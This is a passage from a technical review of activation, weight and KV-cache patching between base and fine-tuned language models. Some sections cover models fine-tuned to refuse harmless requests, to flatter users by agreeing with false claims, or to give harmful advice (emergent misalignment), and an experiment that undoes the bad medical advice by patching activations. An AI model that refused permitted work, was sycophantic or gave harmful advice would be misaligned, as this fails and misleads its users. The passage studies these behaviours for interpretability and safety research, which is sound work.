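Two random sets of 200 neurons would have far less than 1% in common, so the overlap is much larger than chance. It also varies by task. In the smallest model, the overlap averaged 50.7% across all 20 heads on the capital-letters task and 24.6% on the comma-avoidance task. But both methods multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same similarity score, so some agreement would be likely even if the heads had no special connection to these neurons.

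Copying the weights of the top 5% of components into the base model restored much of its instruction following, and components ranked by weight patching consistently did better than those ranked by activation patching. This is a useful check on the weight-patching scores, but the comparison favours them, because a ranking has an advantage when the test uses the same kind of patching that produced it.

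The scores also helped with merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of a model into one. Sun and colleagues merged the code and instruction versions of Llama-2-13B, giving each version more influence over the components where its score was higher. The merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging and 35.5% for the instruction version alone. Since it outscored the instruction version, preserving the right instruction-following components can't fully explain the result.

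The corresponding experiment for the box task would copy the query, key, value and output matrices of the 56 Value Fetchers into Llama-7B without patching any activations. If accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, the new weights in these heads would be enough to produce the gain. If it stayed near 66%, they would not be enough by themselves, but they might still contribute once other heads had improved, as in the last row of the toy example. Copying the weights of the Value Fetchers and the position heads together would test this.

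### Training only the patched part

Finding the source of a gain does not guarantee that training that component alone will reproduce the gain. Patching gives the base model a finished activation, whereas a component trained alone has to learn to produce that activation from the inputs the base model gives it. The Value Fetchers depend on earlier heads for the position of the object. If those heads in Llama-7B give the wrong position, new weights in the Value Fetchers may not correct the answer.

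Asiaee separates these requirements in a theorem. Let $R$ be the average loss on the task, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights of a model in which training changed only the parts near the patched components. If a change to the model's outputs can alter the loss by at most $L$ times its size, then

$$R(\tilde\theta) \le R(\theta_{\text{ft}}) + L\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})$$

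Here $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched base model and those of the fine-tuned model, and $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average distance between the outputs of the locally trained model and those of the patched one. The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the average distance between the outputs of the locally trained model and those of the fine-tuned model is at most $\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$. For the usual next-token loss, with logits as the outputs, $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$.

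A patching experiment is informative only about $\delta_{\text{patch}}$, and only indirectly, because two models can have the same score but different outputs. The other distance depends on what the small trainable part can compute. Actual training adds further error from limited data and imperfect optimisation. The theorem gives an upper limit, so local training may still succeed when both distances are large, by finding a different solution from the patched model's.

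Asiaee then tested whether patching scores are a good guide to where to train. He attached LoRA adapters to Pythia-410M, which has 24 blocks, each consisting of a layer's attention heads and MLP. He compared five ways of placing the adapters:

- in the blocks containing the heads with the highest patching scores;
- in randomly chosen blocks;
- in the blocks whose weights had moved most during full fine-tuning;
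- in the blocks whose activations differed most between the task and other tasks;
- in all 24 blocks, with a lower rank so that the total size was the same (full LoRA).

The first four methods used 6, 12 or 18 blocks, with adapters of rank 4, 8 or 16. At each of these nine settings, all five methods trained the same number of parameters. With three tasks and three training runs, this made 405 adapters, each trained on 256 examples. The table gives the average loss on test questions in nats per token, where lower is better.

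| Model or placement | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.173 | 4.527 | 9.726 |
| Patching scores | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random blocks | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Largest weight change | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Largest activation difference | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| Full LoRA | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.051 | 0.714 | 1.350 |

On GSM8K, placement by patching scores was the worst of the five methods. It achieved 77% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, compared with 80% for random blocks and 84% for full LoRA, which did better than patching in all three training runs. On MMLU and PubMedQA, patching had the lowest average loss and beat random placement in every run, but the average margins over random placement, 0.003 and 0.014 nats, were smaller than the variation between runs.

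Placement might matter more when very few blocks are trained, so Asiaee repeated the comparison on MMLU and PubMedQA with only one to three blocks. Random placement outperformed patching-guided placement by 0.002 nats on MMLU and 0.053 on PubMedQA, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. In the main test, choosing the blocks whose weights had changed most was also no better than random. So neither patching scores nor the size of the weight change reliably identified good blocks to train.

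This is fairly weak evidence that location is irrelevant. The patching method chose blocks only by the scores of their heads, although MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. When 18 of the 24 blocks are used, any two selections share most of their blocks. MMLU and PubMedQA are also weak tests of whether location matters, because much of the gain came from learning to stop after a short answer, which adapters in almost any place could learn. At its best setting, every method recovered more than 99.8% of the gain on MMLU.

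There was more room for differences on GSM8K, where every method fell 12% to 13% short of the full gain even at its best setting. Patching all the heads and MLP blocks does recover the whole gain. Each method did best with the most trainable parameters, so the adapters may have been too small. The 256 examples may also have been too few, since full fine-tuning used 1,024.

Placing the adapter more precisely might work better. On PubMedQA, Asiaee trained an adapter on only the highest-ranked head in each of 18 blocks, with nearly as many parameters as an adapter covering the whole blocks. Its average loss was 1.01, compared with 1.29 for the whole-block adapter. However, the advantage ranged from 0 to 0.61 nats across the three runs, and both adapters answered "yes" to every test question. Without an adapter on randomly chosen heads for comparison, we also can't tell whether the choice of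 heads helped or whether training any one head per block at a high rank would have worked.

The same problem also arises in editing facts in language models. Asiaee cites Hase and colleagues (2023), whose *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not necessarily predict the best layer to edit. Training a small selected set of components can still work, as *Constructive Circuit Amplification* showed on mathematical word problems. Researchers who use patching scores to choose which components to train should compare the results with those from training a random set of the same size.

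### When a visible change does not carry the gain

Another way to look for a mechanism is to compare the two models' activations and find a structure that fine-tuning has visibly improved. Todd and colleagues found a particularly clear example in the month-arithmetic experiment. On each circle that Llama-3.1-8B uses to represent a number $n$, the number's coordinates are

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

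where $T$ is the period of the circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 have the same position, so the circle records the last digit. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features. Earlier work had shown that the model uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to add the number of the starting month to the number of months that follow.

Fine-tuning mainly sharpened these circles, which have periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Todd and colleagues measured the share of the variation in the activations that an ideal circle explains, from 0 to 1. For the sum of the two numbers, this share rose by an average of 0.23 on these circles, but by only about 0.04 on circles with other periods. Accuracy roughly doubled at the same time, so the cleaner circles might seem to explain the improvement.

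Fine-tuning sharpened the circles, but patching did not support the idea that this explained the gain in accuracy. Copying the 14 circle coordinates for the two numbers raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The 16 directions of greatest difference accounted for most of the gain.

However, the patch covered the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add, whereas the increase of 0.23 was for their sum. Todd and colleagues also patched at layer 18, where earlier work had found that the model computes the sum, so the patch may have supplied the cleaner inputs too late for the model to use them. The result is good evidence that these 14 coordinates don't carry the gain at that layer, but weaker evidence about the circles for the sum or about earlier layers.

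A further experiment makes the null result more surprising. Todd and colleagues trained a second LoRA adapter only to move the same 14 coordinates towards ideal circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Yet copying those coordinates from this model into the base model also had almost no effect.

Training the model to clean up its circles improved the answers, but giving it the cleaned-up circles did not. The adapter was in an early layer, and its new weights could alter many other directions on the way to layer 18. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training had beneficial effects beyond the coordinates it targeted. The source was the early-layer adapter, the visible change was the sharper circles at layer 18, and other directions carried most of the gain.

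They found the same pattern on a second task, in which the model continues text wrapped to a fixed width and must predict where each line ends. Llama-3.1-8B represents the number of characters since the last line break along a helix (a three-dimensional spiral), which is clearest in layer 5. Removing the three directions that contain the helix sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions did not. The base model therefore relies on the helix for this task.

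| Model | Average error in characters | Share of variation explained by an ideal helix | Base model's error after receiving this model's helix coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.5 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 | 12.9 |
| Training on the helix only | 7.3 | 0.93 | 12.9 |

Patching in activations from the model trained only on the helix gave the base model an almost perfect version of a structure it relies on, but recovered only 0.6 of the 6.2 characters gained. Patching later layers, or a different small set of directions, recovered much of this gain. A structure can therefore be necessary for a task and become cleaner during training without accounting for much of the improvement.

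A visible change in the activations is best treated as a hypothesis about how fine-tuning produced the gain. Copying only the changed structure into the base model tests this hypothesis, and copying the same number of random directions provides a baseline. A failed patch doesn't rule the hypothesis out, because the changed structure may help only when other activations change with it. A successful patch can also mislead, because patching selected directions can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

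## What each patching direction tests

Patching fine-tuned activations into the base model tests whether those activations are enough to produce the gain when everything else comes from the base model. Prakash and colleagues patched only in this direction. If patching base activations into the fine-tuned model lowers its score, the fine-tuned model relies on its own activations at the patched sites.

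Recovery measures the result in the first direction. Its counterpart in the second is the loss, the share of the gain that the patch removes:

$$L(S) = \frac{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{patched}}(S)}{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose copying the outputs of Llama-7B's Value Fetchers into Goat-7B lowered Goat-7B's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70. That would remove 0.12 of the 0.16 gained from fine-tuning, or 75%. Patching the same heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B recovered 100% of the gain. The two percentages can differ.

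Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching between two prompts in one model. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and tests whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other. Loos and Eberle apply the same distinction to two models, with the fine-tuned run replacing the clean one.

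### AND and OR

Suppose fine-tuning changed two parts of a network, A and B, which work in parallel and feed a third part that gives the answer. A and B each have the value 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. In an AND network, the answer scores 1 only if both values are 1, while in an OR network it scores 1 if at least one of them is. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two examples for patching within a single model. The table adds a third network, in which A and B each contribute half of the score.

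| How A and B combine | Score | Recovery from patching A into the base model | Loss from patching A into the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | 0% | 100% |
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 100% | 0% |
| Sum | $(a + b)/2$ | 50% | 50% |

The results for B are the same. In the AND network, giving the base model the fine-tuned value of A changes nothing, because B is still 0. The fine-tuned model relies on both parts, and neither is sufficient alone. A researcher who patched one part at a time into the base model would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the OR network, each part is sufficient, and the fine-tuned model relies on neither, because the other part is enough to produce the output. A researcher who only patched base values into the fine-tuned model, one part at a time, would miss both.

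The two directions are more closely connected than the table suggests. Patching A into the base model gives a network with A at 1 and B at 0. Patching the base value of B into the fine-tuned model gives exactly the same network. Therefore

$$R(A) + L(B) = 1$$

The fine-tuned model relies on B for whatever part of the gain A can't produce alone. This holds only if A and B together contain everything fine-tuning changed and neither affects the other.

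Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching parts that work in sequence with an imagined tiny model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing from the input. In a run on the original words, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer. Activations sufficient to restore the answer therefore form a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes. Corrupting activations, or noising, also finds the parts before and after that cross-section.

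The Value Fetchers in the box task are probably such a cross-section, but Goat-7B may still rely on the heads that determine where the Value Fetchers attend, which only the reverse patch could test.

If foreign activations disrupt the model that receives them, they bias the two directions in opposite ways. A fine-tuned-into-base patch will recover less of the gain, making the activations look insufficient. A base-into-fine-tuned patch will lower the score, making the fine-tuned model seem to rely on the replaced activations even if it doesn't. A large drop in score is therefore convincing only if the patched model still works normally. Sharma and Trivedi set a stricter test, asking whether a fine-tuned model that receives the base model's activations starts to act like the base model.

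### Redundancy in trained networks

Components in a language model can interact in ways that resemble logic gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They ran the same circuit search with noising and with denoising, then classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did.

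To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much harm as removing two. For additive connections, removing two did much more harm than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. The AND connections usually came from components with different functions, while the OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that one serves as a backup for another.

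This classification depends on where each search stops. If one direction produces a much longer list than the other, some additive connections will appear on only one list and look like AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two lists at similar lengths. Comparisons of components found by patching two models in opposite directions need the same precaution.

Backups rarely compensate completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, so a reverse patch would still detect the other 30%. But complete redundancy is possible. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), removing the attention in a transformer's second layer left it largely able to do one copying task. Restoring that attention's keys and values in a corrupted run also brought accuracy back to its clean level, so the attention was sufficient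 for the task but not necessary.

Facts learned in fine-tuning may have a similar redundancy. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model can retrieve a new fact, such as who stars in a recent film. The model can extract the fact while it processes the film's name, or recall it just before it answers. They switch between the weights of the base and fine-tuned models instead of patching activations, because replacing part of the residual stream can delete information already there.

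### Patching the KV cache in both directions

Cache patching divides a model's computation into two parts, the cache and the weights that generate each new token from it, like A and B in the toy networks. Loos and Eberle tested the base model generating from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model generating from the base model's cache.

They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the base model here is itself a chat model. They trained each model separately on each of 12 behaviours, using LoRA.

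- Four were conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number.
- Four were dispositions. Three models learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to take up extreme sports, and the researchers measured whether they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). The fourth learned sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claims.
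- Four were capabilities: turning lines from shipping documents into JSON records, parsing requests into trees of labels, and writing out the pronunciation of Georgian words and of Hungarian words.

For each behaviour, they patched the cache to the three extents described earlier, with or without the last prompt token and the generated answer. Each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. The outcomes fall into four groups, and the table gives example rates from the main experiments and further training runs.

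| Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache | Behaviours in the main experiments | Example rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | Loses it | German, lower case, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | German on Qwen2.5: 78–97%, then almost none |
| Shows the behaviour | Keeps it | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama | German on Qwen2.5 after LoRA at 20 times the usual learning rate: 78–97%, then 86% |
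| Does not show it | Loses it | Misalignment on the Qwen models when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | Misalignment after full fine-tuning: at most 1%, then at most 2%, against 5–8% without a patch |
| Does not show it | Keeps it | JSON, parsing and pronunciation | JSON: 0%, then largely preserved |

The second row corresponds to OR and the third to AND. Most behaviours fell into the first or last row, where the behaviour depends on only one part. Conventions and dispositions mostly depended on the cache, and capabilities on the weights that generate the answer.

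Some effects were partial, which the grouping doesn't show. Lower-case writing on Qwen2.5 reached only about 48% in the base model, and patching in the other direction also changed it only partway. After training on bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never gave such answers by itself, but with the fine-tuned cache for the prompt and answer it gave them 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned rate. Sycophancy generally needed the larger patches. Pronunciation belongs in the last row overall, but it did move in part.

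The OR row has only one case from the main experiment, and it is weak evidence of redundancy. Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate before fine-tuning, so the base model's cache may already have supported the behaviour.

Loos and Eberle suggest that, for the behaviours that move with the cache, LoRA acts like a learned instruction in the model's processing of the prompt, activating something the base model can already do. As evidence, they note that ordinary prompting can produce all four conventions about as well as fine-tuning does. A chat model already knows German, so the same signal to use it is enough for every question. In contrast, the JSON task has its own key names, unit conversions and codes, which appear only in the training data. The parsing task uses 117 labels for intents and 77 for their details, and the base model would have to get the right ones from the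 cache at many points in its answer.

The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. A JSON answer passed only if every field was right, and a parse had to match the reference exactly, so the cache could have transferred part of the format without raising the score above 0%. But an answer in German passed if a detector recognised the language, even if the German was poor.

Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers trained a cache specifically to improve reasoning and matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Capabilities therefore failed to transfer in their own experiments because of what fine-tuning puts in the cache, not because the cache can't carry them.

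In most cases the patched models stayed coherent, so the losses are easier to interpret. The main exception was parsing, where 17% to 41% of the fine-tuned models' answers ended in endless repetition when the base model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer. Some of the models' apparent reliance on the cache in that condition was therefore due to the patch disrupting their output.

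Several related studies patch only from the base model into the fine-tuned one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins in every answer, then replaced the residual stream at one layer with the base model's. The habit weakened most when they patched middle layers. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, and Loos and Eberle report that putting the base model's cache before the user's question restored good behaviour. Both results are evidence that the fine-tuned models rely on their altered activations to produce the trained behaviour. Neither shows that those activations would make an untouched base model talk about goblins or give harmful advice. Loos and Eberle also patch in the other direction, which can test for that kind of effect.

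### The effect of the training recipe

Loos and Eberle's main experiments used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They then varied the training for the German behaviour on Qwen2.5, patching every prompt token except the last.

With LoRA, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$. In the other direction, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it received the base model's cache at learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, but it still used German in 64% of answers at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$. Training at the higher rates had given the weights a second way to produce the behaviour, which moved the result from the first row of the table to the second.

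Full fine-tuning followed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. With the base cache, the fine-tuned model answered in German about 60% of the time after training at $10^{-5}$ and 97% after training at $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$. At the highest rates, the fine-tuned cache also became less effective in the base model. It produced German in 72% of answers at $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$ but only 21% at $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, although the fine-tuned model answered in German almost every time. At that rate, the result was close to the last row, where most of the behaviour is in the weights that generate the answer. Training the model harder can therefore be enough to move the same behaviour from one kind of outcome to another.

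Loos and Eberle also made unrestricted updates to only the matrices that LoRA had changed, to test whether the shift came from training more kinds of parameters. The results closely matched full fine-tuning, so the shift must come from removing the low-rank restriction, not from training the embeddings or the normalisation. Rank had little influence at the usual learning rate, where the fine-tuned model relied on its cache at every rank from 1 to 512. At a learning rate of $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$, the share of German answers that survived with the base cache rose from 10–17% at ranks up to 8 to 65% at rank 512.

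The effect extended beyond German. On Qwen2.5, refusal survived in every answer after LoRA training at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. With both methods at $10^{-5}$ on Qwen2.5 and Llama, fully fine-tuned models kept their conventions in 62% to 100% of answers after receiving the base model's prompt cache, compared with 0% to 47% for LoRA models. The training recipe mattered less for capabilities. Even at $10^{-4}$, patching the fine-tuned cache into the base model produced no correct parses or JSON records.

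For conventions, the sufficiency finding was therefore more stable than the reliance finding, which depended heavily on the training recipe. A study that patches only one LoRA model can't show that a behaviour such as refusal generally depends on the cache.

### Why the gain in box tracking moved

Patching the Value Fetchers gave Llama-7B the whole 16-point gain in box tracking, so activations can transfer a gain in capability. The cache results alone might suggest otherwise, but the two results are compatible because the researchers patched different places.

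Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the Value Fetchers and Position Transmitters directly into Llama-7B at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. A cache patch never replaces outputs at the current token, because the recipient always processes that token with its own weights. The box task has a one-word answer, so the recipient would produce it before the last token's cache entry could have any effect.

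A prompt-cache patch from Goat-7B would therefore leave Llama-7B to locate and copy the object with its own heads. The patch would transfer what Goat-7B computed at earlier tokens, including the outputs of the Position Detectors and Structure Readers. Patching either group alone brought no reported improvement, so the gain in box tracking would probably fall mostly in the last row of the table, alongside JSON and parsing. Nobody has reported this experiment, though, and patching the cache could help more than patching those heads, since the cache also carries every other change in how Goat-7B processes the boxes and objects.

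Patching the residual stream also transferred month arithmetic to the base model. When Todd and colleagues copied 16 directions from the fine-tuned model, the base model reached 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, or roughly 82–88% of the gain from fine-tuning. These directions may contain partly computed answers that the base model could not have worked out as well on its own. Whether activations are sufficient for a capability therefore depends on how much of the computation they already include.

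### Repairing a model with clean activations

Patching base activations into a fine-tuned model can also remove an unwanted effect of fine-tuning. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher copied activations from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a version that gave bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The researcher searched all 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the MLP blocks.

1. The researcher ranked these 1,008 units by how much the LoRA adapter had changed them and kept the top 200.
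2. Each of the 200 was patched separately. The score was how much the patch favoured the safe answer over the unsafe one in multiple-choice medical questions.
3. The best units then went through a check on school science questions, to exclude patches that affected the model's general ability.
4. The researcher added the remaining units one at a time, keeping each one only if the medical score improved and the science score stayed within a set limit.

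The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. A separate language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
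| With one direction removed from its activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patch almost restored the original model's behaviour. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few example answers in the prompt and needs no access to the model's activations, also did surprisingly well. With only 36 questions, the difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could be chance, though the difference between one and nine unsafe answers is less likely to be.

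The strong prompting result also helps explain the repair. The fine-tuned model could still give safe advice, so the patch did not have to replace lost medical knowledge. It may only have had to stop the fine-tuned signal from overriding that ability.

The 17 heads raised the multiple-choice margin between safe and unsafe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But they also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Some of their effect was therefore not specific to medicine, although the model's science accuracy stayed at 100%.

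The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only after the researcher loosened the limit in the science check. With 14 units patched, 19 of 30 answers were safe, compared with 3 before the patch and 24 for the original model. Both experiments used a single training run and few questions.

The repair tests whether the bad advice added by fine-tuning relies on the fine-tuned activations in these 17 heads. It does, since the fine-tuned model stops giving bad advice when clean activations replace its own there. For safe advice, the repair looks like a test of sufficiency, because the clean activations restore it. The researcher did not test sufficiency for bad advice, which would mean copying the activations of the same heads from the fine-tuned model into the original one.

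A related test used a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations, on 15 questions. Removing it from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6. Adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, while adding a random direction of the same size lowered it to 12. The real direction produced two unsafe answers, compared with one for the random direction. So the real direction contributes to the bad advice, but there is little evidence that it is enough to produce bad advice by itself.

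On the multiple-choice score, by contrast, adding the real direction cut the original model's safety margin from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction left it at 19.9. Judged by that score alone, the real direction would seem to install the bad advice almost completely.

### Models with conflicting facts

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used clean activations to change which of two contradictory facts a model recalls. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two versions that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. They trained one model on all the biographies and a second, clean model on the same set without the contradictory versions.

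The donor here is a second model fine-tuned from the same starting point, rather than the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. This comparison is better controlled because both models have learned the people's names and the style of the biographies, and differ mainly in the contradictions. Pham and colleagues also repeated the experiment with facts about real people and events.

They gave both models prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and selected cases where the conflicted model gave the version that the clean model had never seen. They then copied attention outputs at the last token from the clean model into the conflicted model and counted how often the answer switched to the clean model's version. First they patched one whole attention layer at a time. Then they patched the 30 heads, from any layer, that contributed most to the unwanted answer on each prompt. For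 comparison, they zeroed the outputs of heads chosen in the same way.

| Model | Invented people: best layer | Invented people: 30 heads | Invented people: heads set to zero | Real facts: 30 heads | Real facts: heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 68.1% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 97.8% | 47.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
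| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 92.1% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 33.1% |

In every model, patching 30 selected heads worked better than patching the best layer. For invented people, patching them also worked much better than setting them to zero in three of the four models, so the clean activations must have contributed information about the right answer.

For real facts, copying the clean activations was only 2 to 10 percentage points better than setting the heads to zero. Zeros contain no information about either fact, so much of the apparent repair came from suppressing the unwanted answer, which let the model produce the other one. This fits Pham and colleagues' interpretation that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger signal determines the answer. Without the zero condition, the repair would have appeared to depend more on the information in the clean activations than it did.

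The heads that mattered also varied from prompt to prompt. When Pham and colleagues patched only heads that ranked near the top for at least half of the prompts, the answer switched in at most 51.5% of cases for invented people and 29.3% for real facts. They found no evidence of a fixed set of heads that resolves such conflicts, although a more thorough search might find one.

### Where the change was learned

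Neither repair identifies the weights where the model learned the unwanted behaviour, because a clean activation can also block an altered signal at a head that training never changed.

The medical model may be an example of this. The researcher describes its adapter as a rank-one change to the output matrices of the MLP blocks. If that is all it changed, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and the bad advice must come from changes to other weights. This is uncertain, because the search began by ranking both heads and MLP slices by how much the adapter had changed them, which suggests it changed some heads. However, the size of a unit's change was a poor predictor of the effect of patching it, with a rank correlation of −0.167.

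The study of conflicting facts has the same gap. Pham and colleagues found the strongest effects in the last few layers and concluded that the conflict arises there. The two answers compete in those layers, but the model may have stored the facts in much earlier ones. The researchers patched only attention, although earlier work had linked MLP blocks to the recall of facts. At the last token, a late attention head may just be carrying a name that an earlier MLP block retrieved.

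Weight patching could help settle the medical case. Restoring the original weights of the 17 heads and, separately, of the MLP blocks would show which are a source of the bad advice.

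## Swapping whole stacks of layers between the two models

Comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version often find the largest effects in the late layers, as Pham and colleagues did with conflicting facts. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern for instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models converge on their next-token prediction later in the network than their base models do, and swapping late MLP blocks shifted the point of convergence more than swapping early or middle ones. Putting the instruction-tuned late blocks into base models increased the average distance between the last layers' provisional predictions and the final prediction by 0.34 nats, while the opposite swap reduced it by 0.51 nats.

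Even if the late layers show a strong effect, they may still need the changed input that they get from the fine-tuned early layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests this by combining the early layers of either model with the late layers of either model.

### Four combinations of early and late layers

Zhou cuts both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way through the network. Joining the early layers of either model to the late layers of either model gives four combinations, of which two are the original models and two are hybrids. $Y$ denotes the score and is labeled with two letters, the first for the source of the early layers and the second for the source of the late layers (b for base, f for fine-tuned).

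| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | $Y_{bb}$, the base model | $Y_{bf}$, a hybrid |
| Fine-tuned early layers | $Y_{fb}$, a hybrid | $Y_{ff}$, the fine-tuned model |

Both models continue each prompt, taking the most probable token at every step, until their tokens first differ. The score $Y$ is the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token at that position. All four runs use the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so they differ only in their layers.

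Replacing the base late layers with the fine-tuned ones has one effect after the base model's early layers and another after the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y_{bf} - Y_{bb}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ft}} = Y_{ff} - Y_{fb}$$

Zhou's measure is the difference between them:

$$C = \Delta_{\text{ft}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$$

If $C$ is near zero, the change in the late layers works equally well on either model's early state. If $C$ is positive, it works better on the fine-tuned model's early state.

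### The same four runs as two patches

Each hybrid is also the result of patching the whole residual stream at the cut. Patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model gives $Y_{fb}$, so this patch gains $Y_{fb} - Y_{bb}$. Patching from the base model into the fine-tuned model gives $Y_{bf}$, so this patch loses $Y_{ff} - Y_{bf}$. Rearranging the terms of $C$ gives

$$C = (Y_{ff} - Y_{fb}) - (Y_{bf} - Y_{bb}) = \underbrace{(Y_{ff} - Y_{bf})}_{\text{loss}} - \underbrace{(Y_{fb} - Y_{bb})}_{\text{gain}}$$

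$C$ therefore measures how much the results of the two patching directions differ. Suppose the base model scores −2.0, the fine-tuned model scores 3.0, the hybrid with fine-tuned early layers scores −1.0, and the hybrid with fine-tuned late layers scores −0.5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Late-layer effect after base state | −0.5 − (−2.0) | 1.5 |
| Late-layer effect after fine-tuned state | 3.0 − (−1.0) | 4.0 |
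| $C$ from the late-layer effects | 4.0 − 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from the fine-tuned-into-base patch | −1.0 − (−2.0) | 1.0 |
| Loss from the base-into-fine-tuned patch | 3.0 − (−0.5) | 3.5 |
| $C$ from the two patches | 3.5 − 1.0 | 2.5 |

As percentages of the full difference between the models, here 5.0, the gain is a 20% recovery and the loss is 70%. The loss exceeds the gain by 50 percentage points, which is $C$ divided by 5.0. On this scale, the earlier AND network scores +100%, the OR network scores −100%, and the network that adds its parts scores 0%.

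The formula for $C$ is symmetric in the early and late layers. Zhou calls $C$ an "upstream-dependence interaction", but a positive value is equally good evidence that the new early layers work better with the new late layers.

Zhou recommends reporting $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ together with $C$, because a $C$ near zero could mean either that the late layers improve the score by themselves or that fine-tuning left them almost unchanged. If $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ is large and $C$ is small, the late change works in the base model. It depends on the fine-tuned early layers when $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ is small and $C$ is large. A researcher who has already swapped the late layers inside the fine-tuned model can distinguish these cases by also swapping them inside the base model.

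### Five base and instruction-tuned pairs

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting instructions and safety. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers raised the score by 0.759 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 2.439 logits when they followed the instruction-tuned model's early layers.

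$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680 \text{ logits}$$

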